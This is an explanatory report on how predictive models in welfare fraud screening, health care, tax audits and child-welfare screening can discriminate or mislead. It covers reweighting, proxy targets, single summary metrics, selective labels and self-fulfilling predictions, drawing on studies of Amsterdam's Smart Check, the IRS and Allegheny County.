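The city tried to correct the first model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training but leaves the cases and labels as they are. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard method. The developer counts the cases in each combination of group and label, works out how many there would be if group and label were unrelated, and divides that expected number by the actual count to get the weight.

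Suppose 600 of 1,000 training cases are Western and 500 are worth investigating. If the two were unrelated, 600 × 500 / 1,000 = 300 cases would be both. If only 260 are, each of those 260 gets a weight of 300 / 260, or about 1.15.

| Group and label | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |
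| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |

With these weights, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy. The learning algorithm is then less likely to treat facts common among non-Western applicants as signs of an error. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the four combinations in the same directions, though it may have used a different formula.

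The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The Pulitzer Center reported that it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. According to its public entry in the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and picked out applications better than staff did.

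Other gaps had widened. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked for bias against parents at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned in a letter that a model could pass a test on migration background and still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background.

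Ionescu and colleagues measured the side effects of reweighting in 3,000 simulated datasets. In one set-up, a minority made up a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The share of minority cases missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer watching only accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

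Reweighting pulls each group's scores towards the overall base rate. The overall rate is closer to the larger group's own rate, so the smaller group's scores move further. In the simulations, a lower score was harmful because it meant a missed illness. In Amsterdam, a lower score spared people an investigation, so reweighting would probably help non-Western applicants and shift needless investigations to others. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the old labels were right. The simulated models also used group membership as an input, which Smart Check did not, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may be less predictable without it.

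Changing the training data can also make a fairness test too easy to pass. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites Sariola and colleagues' study of hiring data. After they resampled the data to give groups equal base rates, the usual measures showed parity, but separate audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that a flag was about as likely to be right as under the old process. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the first model's biases.

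The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about false positives if they make the same comparison, because when investigations rise and the share that find a problem barely changes, the number of needless investigations rises too. The evaluation may have used a different baseline. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

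The audit also has weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and gave them only totals. The journalists also could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

Chance may explain some of the new bias. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.6. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, but nobody has established the cause.

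Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

### What a higher threshold would have changed

Lighthouse Reports judges that the threshold was too low, probably because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among applicants. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, which would have meant fewer investigations and fewer needless ones. It could have set the threshold so that the model flagged 7%, the same share that caseworkers used to flag.

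Recalibration would not have changed the order in which the model ranked applicants. Pollanen proves that rescaling a model's scores leaves the likelihood ratio at every corresponding threshold the same, so recalibration would not have made the model better at telling faulty applications from sound ones. Judging by the published figures, the first model seems to have been poor at this. Among Dutch applicants, it flagged faulty applications at 1.7 times the rate of sound ones, and among non-Dutch applicants at only 1.35 times the rate. If 7% of applications in each group deserved investigation, about 11% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 9% of those on non-Dutch applicants would be correct. A stricter threshold would probably improve these percentages, but results at a single threshold are not enough to show by how much.

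A higher threshold would also not have reliably removed the bias against women and Dutch nationals. If sound applications from one group tend to score higher than those from others, that group will still account for too many of the false positives. As in the police's face searches, the gap between the groups' false positive rates could shrink in percentage points while the ratio between them grows.

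Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise false positive rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to match the first group's, at 26.9%, by wrongly flagging more people in the second group. Amsterdam would also have had to use each applicant's nationality, which it had deliberately kept out of the model, and treat people with the same score differently because of their nationality.

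### Did the safeguards work?

The city tested its model for bias, tried it on a limited number of applications, and abandoned it when the results were bad. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining the model for perhaps another 12 months. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks that finding a solution takes trial and error, and asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

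The other reading is that the city should never have built the model. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop in March 2022, before the first bias results. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed some variables in response, including age, but went ahead. De Zwart credits the city with using every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend, but still calls the project "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objected that councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

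Narayanan (2025) generalizes this position in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that fairness measures can at best alert people that a whole system of decisions may be discriminatory, and that developers should not treat them as constraints to satisfy. Narayanan asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to detaining someone for a crime they might commit, or to a score that is hard to challenge.

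The pilot supports the first reading in one respect, because it exposed problems that the earlier tests had missed. But it could not have answered the Participation Council's objection to processing so much personal data, which would apply to an unbiased model as well. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has not given up algorithms in general. In a letter a month before the pilot ended, the city government said that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

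Stopping the pilot also had a drawback that neither side disputes. Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

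## What if the model is tuned to predict the wrong thing?

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past cases that staff had judged worth investigating, so its developers could measure only how well the model reproduced those judgements. Accuracy, precision and recall all compare a model's output with its target. If the target is a poor proxy for what the policy is meant to address, a model can score well on all three and still pick the wrong people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* lists proxy outcomes among the reasons accurate models sometimes fail to improve people's lives.

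Suppose an agency's records mark 500 past claims as wrong. In 350 of them, the claimant made a serious error. The other 150 were sound, but the agency refused them because the claimant never answered a letter. The developer's first model flags 200 of the real errors and nothing else, so its measured recall is 40%. The developer then adds data on how often claimants move house, which helps predict who will not reply, and the new model flags the 150 sound claims as well. Measured recall rises to 70% and precision stays at 100%, but the model finds no more real errors than before, and 43% of the people it flags had sound claims. Further tuning on these records will not remove them, because the records mark their claims as wrong.

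### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so organisations use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The researchers had access to its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, which is unusual for outsiders.

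The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

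At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The cost predictions were about right for both groups, so a developer who checked calibration by race would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

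Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, such as transport and work, and to lower trust between Black patients and their doctors. Software that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient, so better cost predictions would not have helped.

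To estimate how many Black patients the software passed over, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could do this, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the software was trying to predict.

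A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The team trained three new models that differed only in their target, then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
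| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first and last models are almost equally good at finding avoidable costs, but one selects nearly twice as large a share of Black patients as the other. Doctors' discretion made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

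The team then contacted the company that made the software, and the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. In an experiment, the company and the researchers changed only the model's target, to one that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The article describes improvements to the commercial product as a goal for a future version.

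### Whom the IRS audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is the largest cash support programme in the United States. It tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, even those who owe no tax, and gives more to those with children. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, audits EITC claimants at more than four times the rate of other taxpayers.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the estimates against voter records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC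 claims but faced 43% of EITC audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

Computers select most of these returns without using race. The main selection program looks for people who claim too much in credits, which is only one way to underpay tax. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether this target mattered using data from the IRS's random audits, which check returns almost line by line. They ranked EITC returns in different ways and selected the same share each time, about 1.45%. The audit rates below come from the more cautious of their two methods.

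| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Audits that find underpayment | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
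| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |

The two models have about the same precision, so a developer comparing them on that measure would have little reason to prefer either. But the first would audit Black claimants at 2.6 times the rate of other claimants, and the second would audit them at about a quarter of other claimants' rate. The second model's audits also find 70% more money on average.

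The model picks out different kinds of mistake depending on its target. People who overclaim credits have often claimed a child who does not meet the rules. An estimated 27% of Black claimants make this kind of error, compared with 16% of others. One likely reason is that the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest underpayments come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Their underpayments can be larger than an overclaimed credit, which was capped at $6,143 in 2014, because there is no limit on how much income someone can hide.

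The choice of target explains only part of the gap. In the simulation with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap was 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 in reality. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black.

Political pressure helped set the target. In 1997 the Clinton administration and House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the EITC in return for tougher enforcement. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper by official estimates. Reports on these payments led Congress and federal auditors to press for more EITC audits, according to Treasury's Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), an advisory body. But Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put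 credit overclaims ahead of other underpayments.

### A high success rate or a large sum

A target can also mislead by leaving out how much is at stake. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compares models that predict whether a taxpayer is likely to have underpaid by more than $200 with models that predict the amount underpaid. It uses data from random audits of taxpayers at all incomes. Each model selected 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, or about 1.1 million people a year. Precision here is the share of audits that find an underpayment above $200. One of the models is linear and resembles the method the IRS has historically used, although the team did not have the agency's own models.

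| Model | Target | Precision | Underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Chance of underpayment | 87.2% | $6.07 billion |
| Random forest | Chance of underpayment | 96.5% | $3.05 billion |
| Random forest | Amount of underpayment | 76.7% | $10.22 billion |

Audits chosen by the most precise model found the least money. The model mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody from the top fifth, although random audits show that the frequency and size of underpayments rise with income. The model that predicted the amount of underpayment shifted audits towards high earners.

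A model tuned to precision selects the returns most likely to contain mistakes, and mistakes are easier to predict on simple returns. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a simple return understates the tax by $1,000 and a 60% chance that a complicated one understates it by $20,000. An agency that wants a high success rate would audit the first, even though the expected underpayment is $950 on the first and $12,000 on the second.

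Black and colleagues also tried keeping the original target and adding fairness constraints. When they trained the random forest to give income groups equal error rates, it found only $0.53 billion. Changing the target reduced the burden on lower earners and more than tripled the money found. But 23% of audits then fell on people who had underpaid by no more than $200, up from 3.5%.

The cost of audits is the strongest reason for selecting the poorest taxpayers. The IRS audits most EITC claimants by post, while examiners often meet richer taxpayers in person, and an audit in the top tenth of incomes costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audit. When the team set a budget of $125 million and chose the returns with the highest predicted yield per dollar spent, nearly all the audits were of people with low incomes, even with a model that predicted amounts.

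This approach yielded an estimated $21.1 billion, compared with $2.2 billion when the model selected the largest predicted underpayments until the budget ran out. An agency short of funds therefore has a financial reason to audit the poor. But the calculation leaves out the costs to taxpayers, and the IRS typically freezes a low-income family's refund during an audit.

Postal audits also inflate the success rate. If a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as having found an error. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75% of the EITC postal audits went against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the IRS judged its selection program mainly by how few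 audits ended with no change. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO warned that, because the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it could select returns like those of people who had not replied, instead of those with confirmed errors. GAO recommended leaving cases where the taxpayer did not reply out of the measure, and the IRS agreed.

### What the IRS changed

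Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023 and attributed it to postal audits of EITC claimants. That September, IRS (2023) announced that it had changed how its risk score uses information about where children live. Its tests suggested that the change would reduce the disparity and raise the return on each audit.

In 2024 the agency introduced a new scoring model and greatly reduced the number of EITC audits. It also planned two pilots, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. One tests a machine-learning model that could replace the existing selection rules. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for wrongly claimed business expenses, partly to test the finding that focusing on larger underpayments would reduce the disparity.

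When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results from either pilot and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It agreed to set one and to monitor the demographics of audits each year. Results from the first pilot were due in about 2026. The evidence so far does not show that the gap has narrowed. Fewer audits burden fewer people, but if the IRS halved the 2014 rates for both groups, it would still audit Black claimants almost three times as often as others.

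### Comparing imperfect targets

Developers can fairly reply that every measurable target is a proxy. Health has no single measure, and a count of chronic conditions ignores how severe each one is. Policing models predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look. A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts removal from the home rather than abuse. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target, since the care programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used health algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

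The reply does not make all proxies equally good, and an agency can compare them before choosing. The health and tax studies suggest four checks:

1. Find out what can produce a positive case in the records. If an unanswered letter counts as an error, the agency should separate those cases from confirmed errors.
2. Train a model on each candidate target with the same data, select the same number of people with each, and compare who they are. Precision alone would not have revealed the difference between the two EITC models.
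3. Judge each selection by the other targets as well as its own. In the health study, moving from cost to chronic conditions reduced the share of costs in the top 3% by about a quarter and raised the share of chronic conditions by about two fifths.
4. Compare groups with the same score on something closer to the policy's purpose, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

Staff could also read a sample of the cases that the model selects when tuned to one target but not another, and ask which people the programme was meant to reach.

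These checks need data on cases selected independently of the existing system. Elzayn and colleagues could measure hidden business income among EITC claimants because the IRS audits roughly 14,000 randomly selected returns a year. An agency that investigates only the cases its model flags has no record of what the model misses.

Comparing targets can also reveal tradeoffs that officials have to weigh. If the IRS chose EITC audits to target total underpayment instead of credit overclaims, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of those returns costs about $370, compared with $23 for other returns, so the average cost of an audit would rise from roughly $33 to $345. The average audit would also find about $4,200 more. But the IRS has a limited number of examiners who can do the harder audits, so in the short term it would probably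 have to audit fewer claimants, and more people who wrongly claim a child would keep the money.

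## Why do the people who use the results not see the harm?

Officials who decide whether to keep a model rarely look at its individual errors. They usually see a summary figure, a score on a screen, or the agency's own records of past cases, and all of these can look good while the model does harm.

### What a single figure leaves out

Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who build or manage predictive models for public bodies in five countries. One, at a regional police department, was predicting where car accidents would happen. The data had 40 million records and very few accidents, so the model appeared to have "100% accuracy", which impressed senior managers even though its precision was only 20%.

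Suppose that 4,000 of the 40 million records involve an accident, and that the model flags 10,000 records, 2,000 of them correctly. Its precision is 20% and it misses half the accidents, but its accuracy is 99.975%. A model that never predicted an accident would have a slightly higher accuracy, 99.99%. The modeller thought that managers understood only plainer statements, such as "there is a one in five chance of an accident here tomorrow".

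AUC stays the same whichever threshold an agency uses. In the benefits example it is about 0.86, calculated by plotting recall against the false positive rate at the three thresholds and joining the points with straight lines. An official who knows only that figure cannot tell whether the agency will wrongly suspend 20 households or 1,100, or which households they will be. The official would have to ask for the threshold, which British police chiefs would not disclose for their face searches.

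Some agencies agree on an accuracy figure before anyone builds the model. A contractor who scored gang members on their risk of involvement in knife crime told Veale and colleagues about agreeing on around 75% accuracy with the police department in advance. The contractor argued that this made it easier to keep the model simple enough to understand. But two models with 75% accuracy can make very different mistakes. In a group of 100 people with 10 future offenders, one model could find all 10 and wrongly flag 25 others, while another could find none and wrongly flag 15.

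Managers do not always defer to performance figures. An analytics lead at a tax agency found that clients lost faith in a model because it left out their favourite risk indicators, even though they had not looked at its results. Elsewhere, accuracy matters a great deal. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked two ethicists to review a model that scores reports of child neglect. They concluded that the model was more accurate than the county's existing way of deciding, and that choosing a less accurate method would raise "significant ethical issues". Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) singled this out as the most important point on which it agreed with them.

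### One score for a whole household

When someone reports possible neglect to Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them since August 2016. State law requires an investigation if a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool can affect the decision only on other calls.

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) reports an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and researchers from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, using data obtained from the county. The model estimates the probability that the county will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years. The public description, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead calls the score an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm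 within two years". Removal is the agency's decision, and the agency may remove a child who would have been safe at home or leave a child in a home that is unsafe. Someone who read only the county's description would not know that the model predicts removal as a proxy for harm.

The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the cases in a test set from 2010 to 2014, so a score of 20 means that the child's estimated probability would be in the top 5% of that set. The county removes fewer than half of the children with this score, but a screener could easily take 20 out of 20 to mean that removal is almost certain.

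Screeners also see either the highest score among all the children on a referral or a label based partly on that score, not a score for each child. The label determines what happens by default.

| Label | Condition | Default |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Someone scores 18 or more, and at least one child is under 16 | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides this |
| Low risk | Everyone scores 12 or less, and every child is at least 7 | Do not investigate |
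| None | All other households | The screener decides |

The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the oldest child's score gets the whole household labelled high risk.

Taking the highest score in a household makes large families look riskier. About 15% of individual children score 18 or more, because each of the top three scores covers 5% of children. If the scores of children in the same household were unrelated, the chance that at least one of n children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ. This is 28% for two children, 39% for three and 56% for five. Siblings share much of their data, so the real increase is smaller.

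When the ACLU applied the county's rule to the data from 2010 to 2014, 33% of Black households (those with at least one Black person on the referral) were high risk, compared with 20% of other households. When people were scored individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black people got each score except 1 and 20. Family size does not explain the household gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

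County officials could not have learned this from the usual performance figures. The developers had generally reported how well the model predicted outcomes for individual children. The ACLU compared six methods of combining scores and outcomes, and the developers' method often gave the best results. Methods closer to how screeners use the tool sometimes gave a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial gaps.

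### Choices that hardly change the AUC

The developers also selected the model by its AUC. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they called the cut-off for including a variable "rather arbitrary". The ACLU retrained the model without some of the more contentious variables to find out how much they contributed.

When the ACLU left out juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. These records affected 27% of Black households and 9% of others, and without them the share of affected families that the tool labelled high risk would have fallen by more than 10%. The ACLU also removed variables that a family can never change, which show whether someone has ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits, and the AUC was again 0.737. Among referrals with at least five people's records, the gap between the shares of Black and other households that the tool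 would send for investigation narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

A developer who looks only at AUC has almost no reason to prefer one of these models over another, even though the choice can determine whether an investigator visits a family.

The tool also used records of behavioural health care, which can reveal a disability. The county said that data connected with disabilities help to predict removals, and that it knew of no concerns about these variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback (Fortune, 2023). The ACLU's later audit weakens this defence. When two people's data were otherwise identical, a connection to an alleged perpetrator with a behavioural health record sometimes raised the score by up to three points, enough to move a child from 15 to 18. Yet a model trained without these records had a very similar AUC, presumably because other variables contained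 much of the same information.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The audit is limited because it mainly covers a version the county used in 2021. By 2023 the county had moved to a newer version, which the ACLU believed kept several of the same design choices.

### Outcomes that nobody records

An agency often learns the truth only about the people it acts on, which researchers call the selective labels problem. After a year at the middle threshold, the benefits agency has checked 400 claims and found a serious error in 220, so it knows its precision is 55%. But it has no results for the other 9,600 claims, and its records would look the same if the model had missed 28 errors or 2,800 instead of 280. Recall calculated from these records alone would be 100%, because the only errors in them are ones the model flagged.

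Allegheny County trained and tested its model on calls it had investigated, but the tool also scores calls that screeners go on to reject. The AUC of 0.739 therefore measures how well the model ranks calls that staff had already judged worth investigating.

Missing outcomes can even make a model appear to improve. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates such a bank with data on real borrowers from Taiwan, China and the United States. The simulated bank starts with a random sample of customers. In each later round it scores new applicants, lends only to those the model predicts will repay, adds them to its records and retrains the model. The paper compares the resulting model with one that learned from all the applicants, including those the bank refused.

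The bank's model had much higher recall than the comparison model. Its precision was slightly higher with one learning algorithm and about the same with another. Its accuracy fell in nearly every test, but an observer could blame a changing market. Judged by recall and precision, the system seemed to be improving or holding steady, while the bank was learning from an increasingly one-sided set of customers.

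A simplified example shows how recall can rise while the model stays the same. Here a positive prediction means the applicant will repay. The bank lends to all of its first 1,000 applicants, then only to those the model approves among the next 2,000.

| | Records after 1,000 applicants | Records after 3,000 applicants | Truth for all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model, repays | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
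| Approved by the model, defaults | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Rejected by the model, would repay | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Rejected by the model, would default | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 90.9% | 96.8% | 90.9% |

The bank has refused 100 people who would have repaid, and its records don't show any of those refusals as mistakes. A manager would see recall rise by six percentage points.

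Scarone and Baeza-Yates describe the model as increasingly unfair, by which they mean that it harms the applicants it misjudges. They did not compare groups of borrowers. They found that accuracy can be a poor guide to this harm. When they chose a threshold for the American data by counting the refusal of a good borrower as five times as bad as a loan to someone who defaults, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.1%.

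### Predictions that come true because of the decision

A decision can also change the outcome that an agency later uses to judge its model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that treats all its patients with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the people it would help.

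Suppose 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and 1,000 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to patients with slow-growing tumours, and 700 of them survive for six months with or without it. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 500 survive that long with radiotherapy and 300 without it. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive for six months and that the others will not.

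| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 700 | 700 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 500 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 58% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a model with only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of recall and the share of negative cases it classifies correctly. Before the change, the AUC is the average of 700/1,200 and 500/800, or 0.60. Afterwards, both shares are 700/1,000, so the AUC rises to 0.70. The new policy causes 200 extra deaths within six months, and each counts as a correct prediction.

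A calibration check would show that something had changed. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of surviving, but only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has had no effect on outcomes. The hospital is either treating the same patients as before or has changed treatment only for patients to whom it makes no difference. But poor calibration does not show whether the change helped or harmed patients. If the hospital retrained the model on its new records, the predictions would be right again, but those records would include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours to show what radiotherapy could have done.

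Helping the people a model flags can lower its measured precision. Suppose a school system's model flags 100 pupils, 60 of whom would drop out without help, and tutoring keeps 30 of those 60 in school. The measured precision falls from 60% to 30%. An official who looked only at precision might end the tutoring even though it works.

When an agency switches to helping only people with good prospects, a rise in AUC therefore means that the new policy did harm if the agency used to help everyone, but did good if it used to help nobody. These results assume that the agency previously treated everyone alike and that the model has a single yes-or-no input, so they do not carry over directly to a model with hundreds of variables. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, however, harmful policies raised the AUC even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1.

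The Allegheny tool may help cause the child removals it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead the county to remove the child. The removal then counts as a correct prediction. The ACLU raises this possibility but does not measure how often it happens.

### What Goodhart's law covers

Many people would attribute these failures to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

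The law fits American tax audits well. An agency that picks returns sensibly will find errors in a high share of its audits. But once the IRS judged its selection program by that share, it had a reason to keep choosing people who do not answer letters, because a missing reply counts as an error. The police chiefs' count of potential matches is similar, since a force can raise it by accepting more false matches.

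The law does not explain the other three failures so well, and an auditor who looked only for staff gaming a target would miss them. Accuracy was a useless measure for the car accident model from the start, whether or not anyone was under pressure to raise it. The bank's recall rises because its records are incomplete, and it would rise even if nobody had made it a target. In the radiotherapy example, the relationship between tumour growth and survival becomes stronger once the hospital acts on it, whereas under the law it should collapse.

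### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Agencies often respond to concerns about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers test this. After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners saw and did. The data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, including the 19 months before the launch.

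Screeners paid attention to the tool. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the calls whose correct score made investigation the default, up from 58% before. But they also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right. Of the calls they investigated in this range, the agency went on to provide services in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others.

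Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners noticed overestimates, except among the highest scores. When the tool wrongly made investigation the default, screeners still investigated 57% of the calls, compared with 66% of all calls with that default. Some of those investigations would have happened anyway, because screeners investigated about 45% of calls overall. Still, human review removed only some of these errors, which send investigators to families without good reason.

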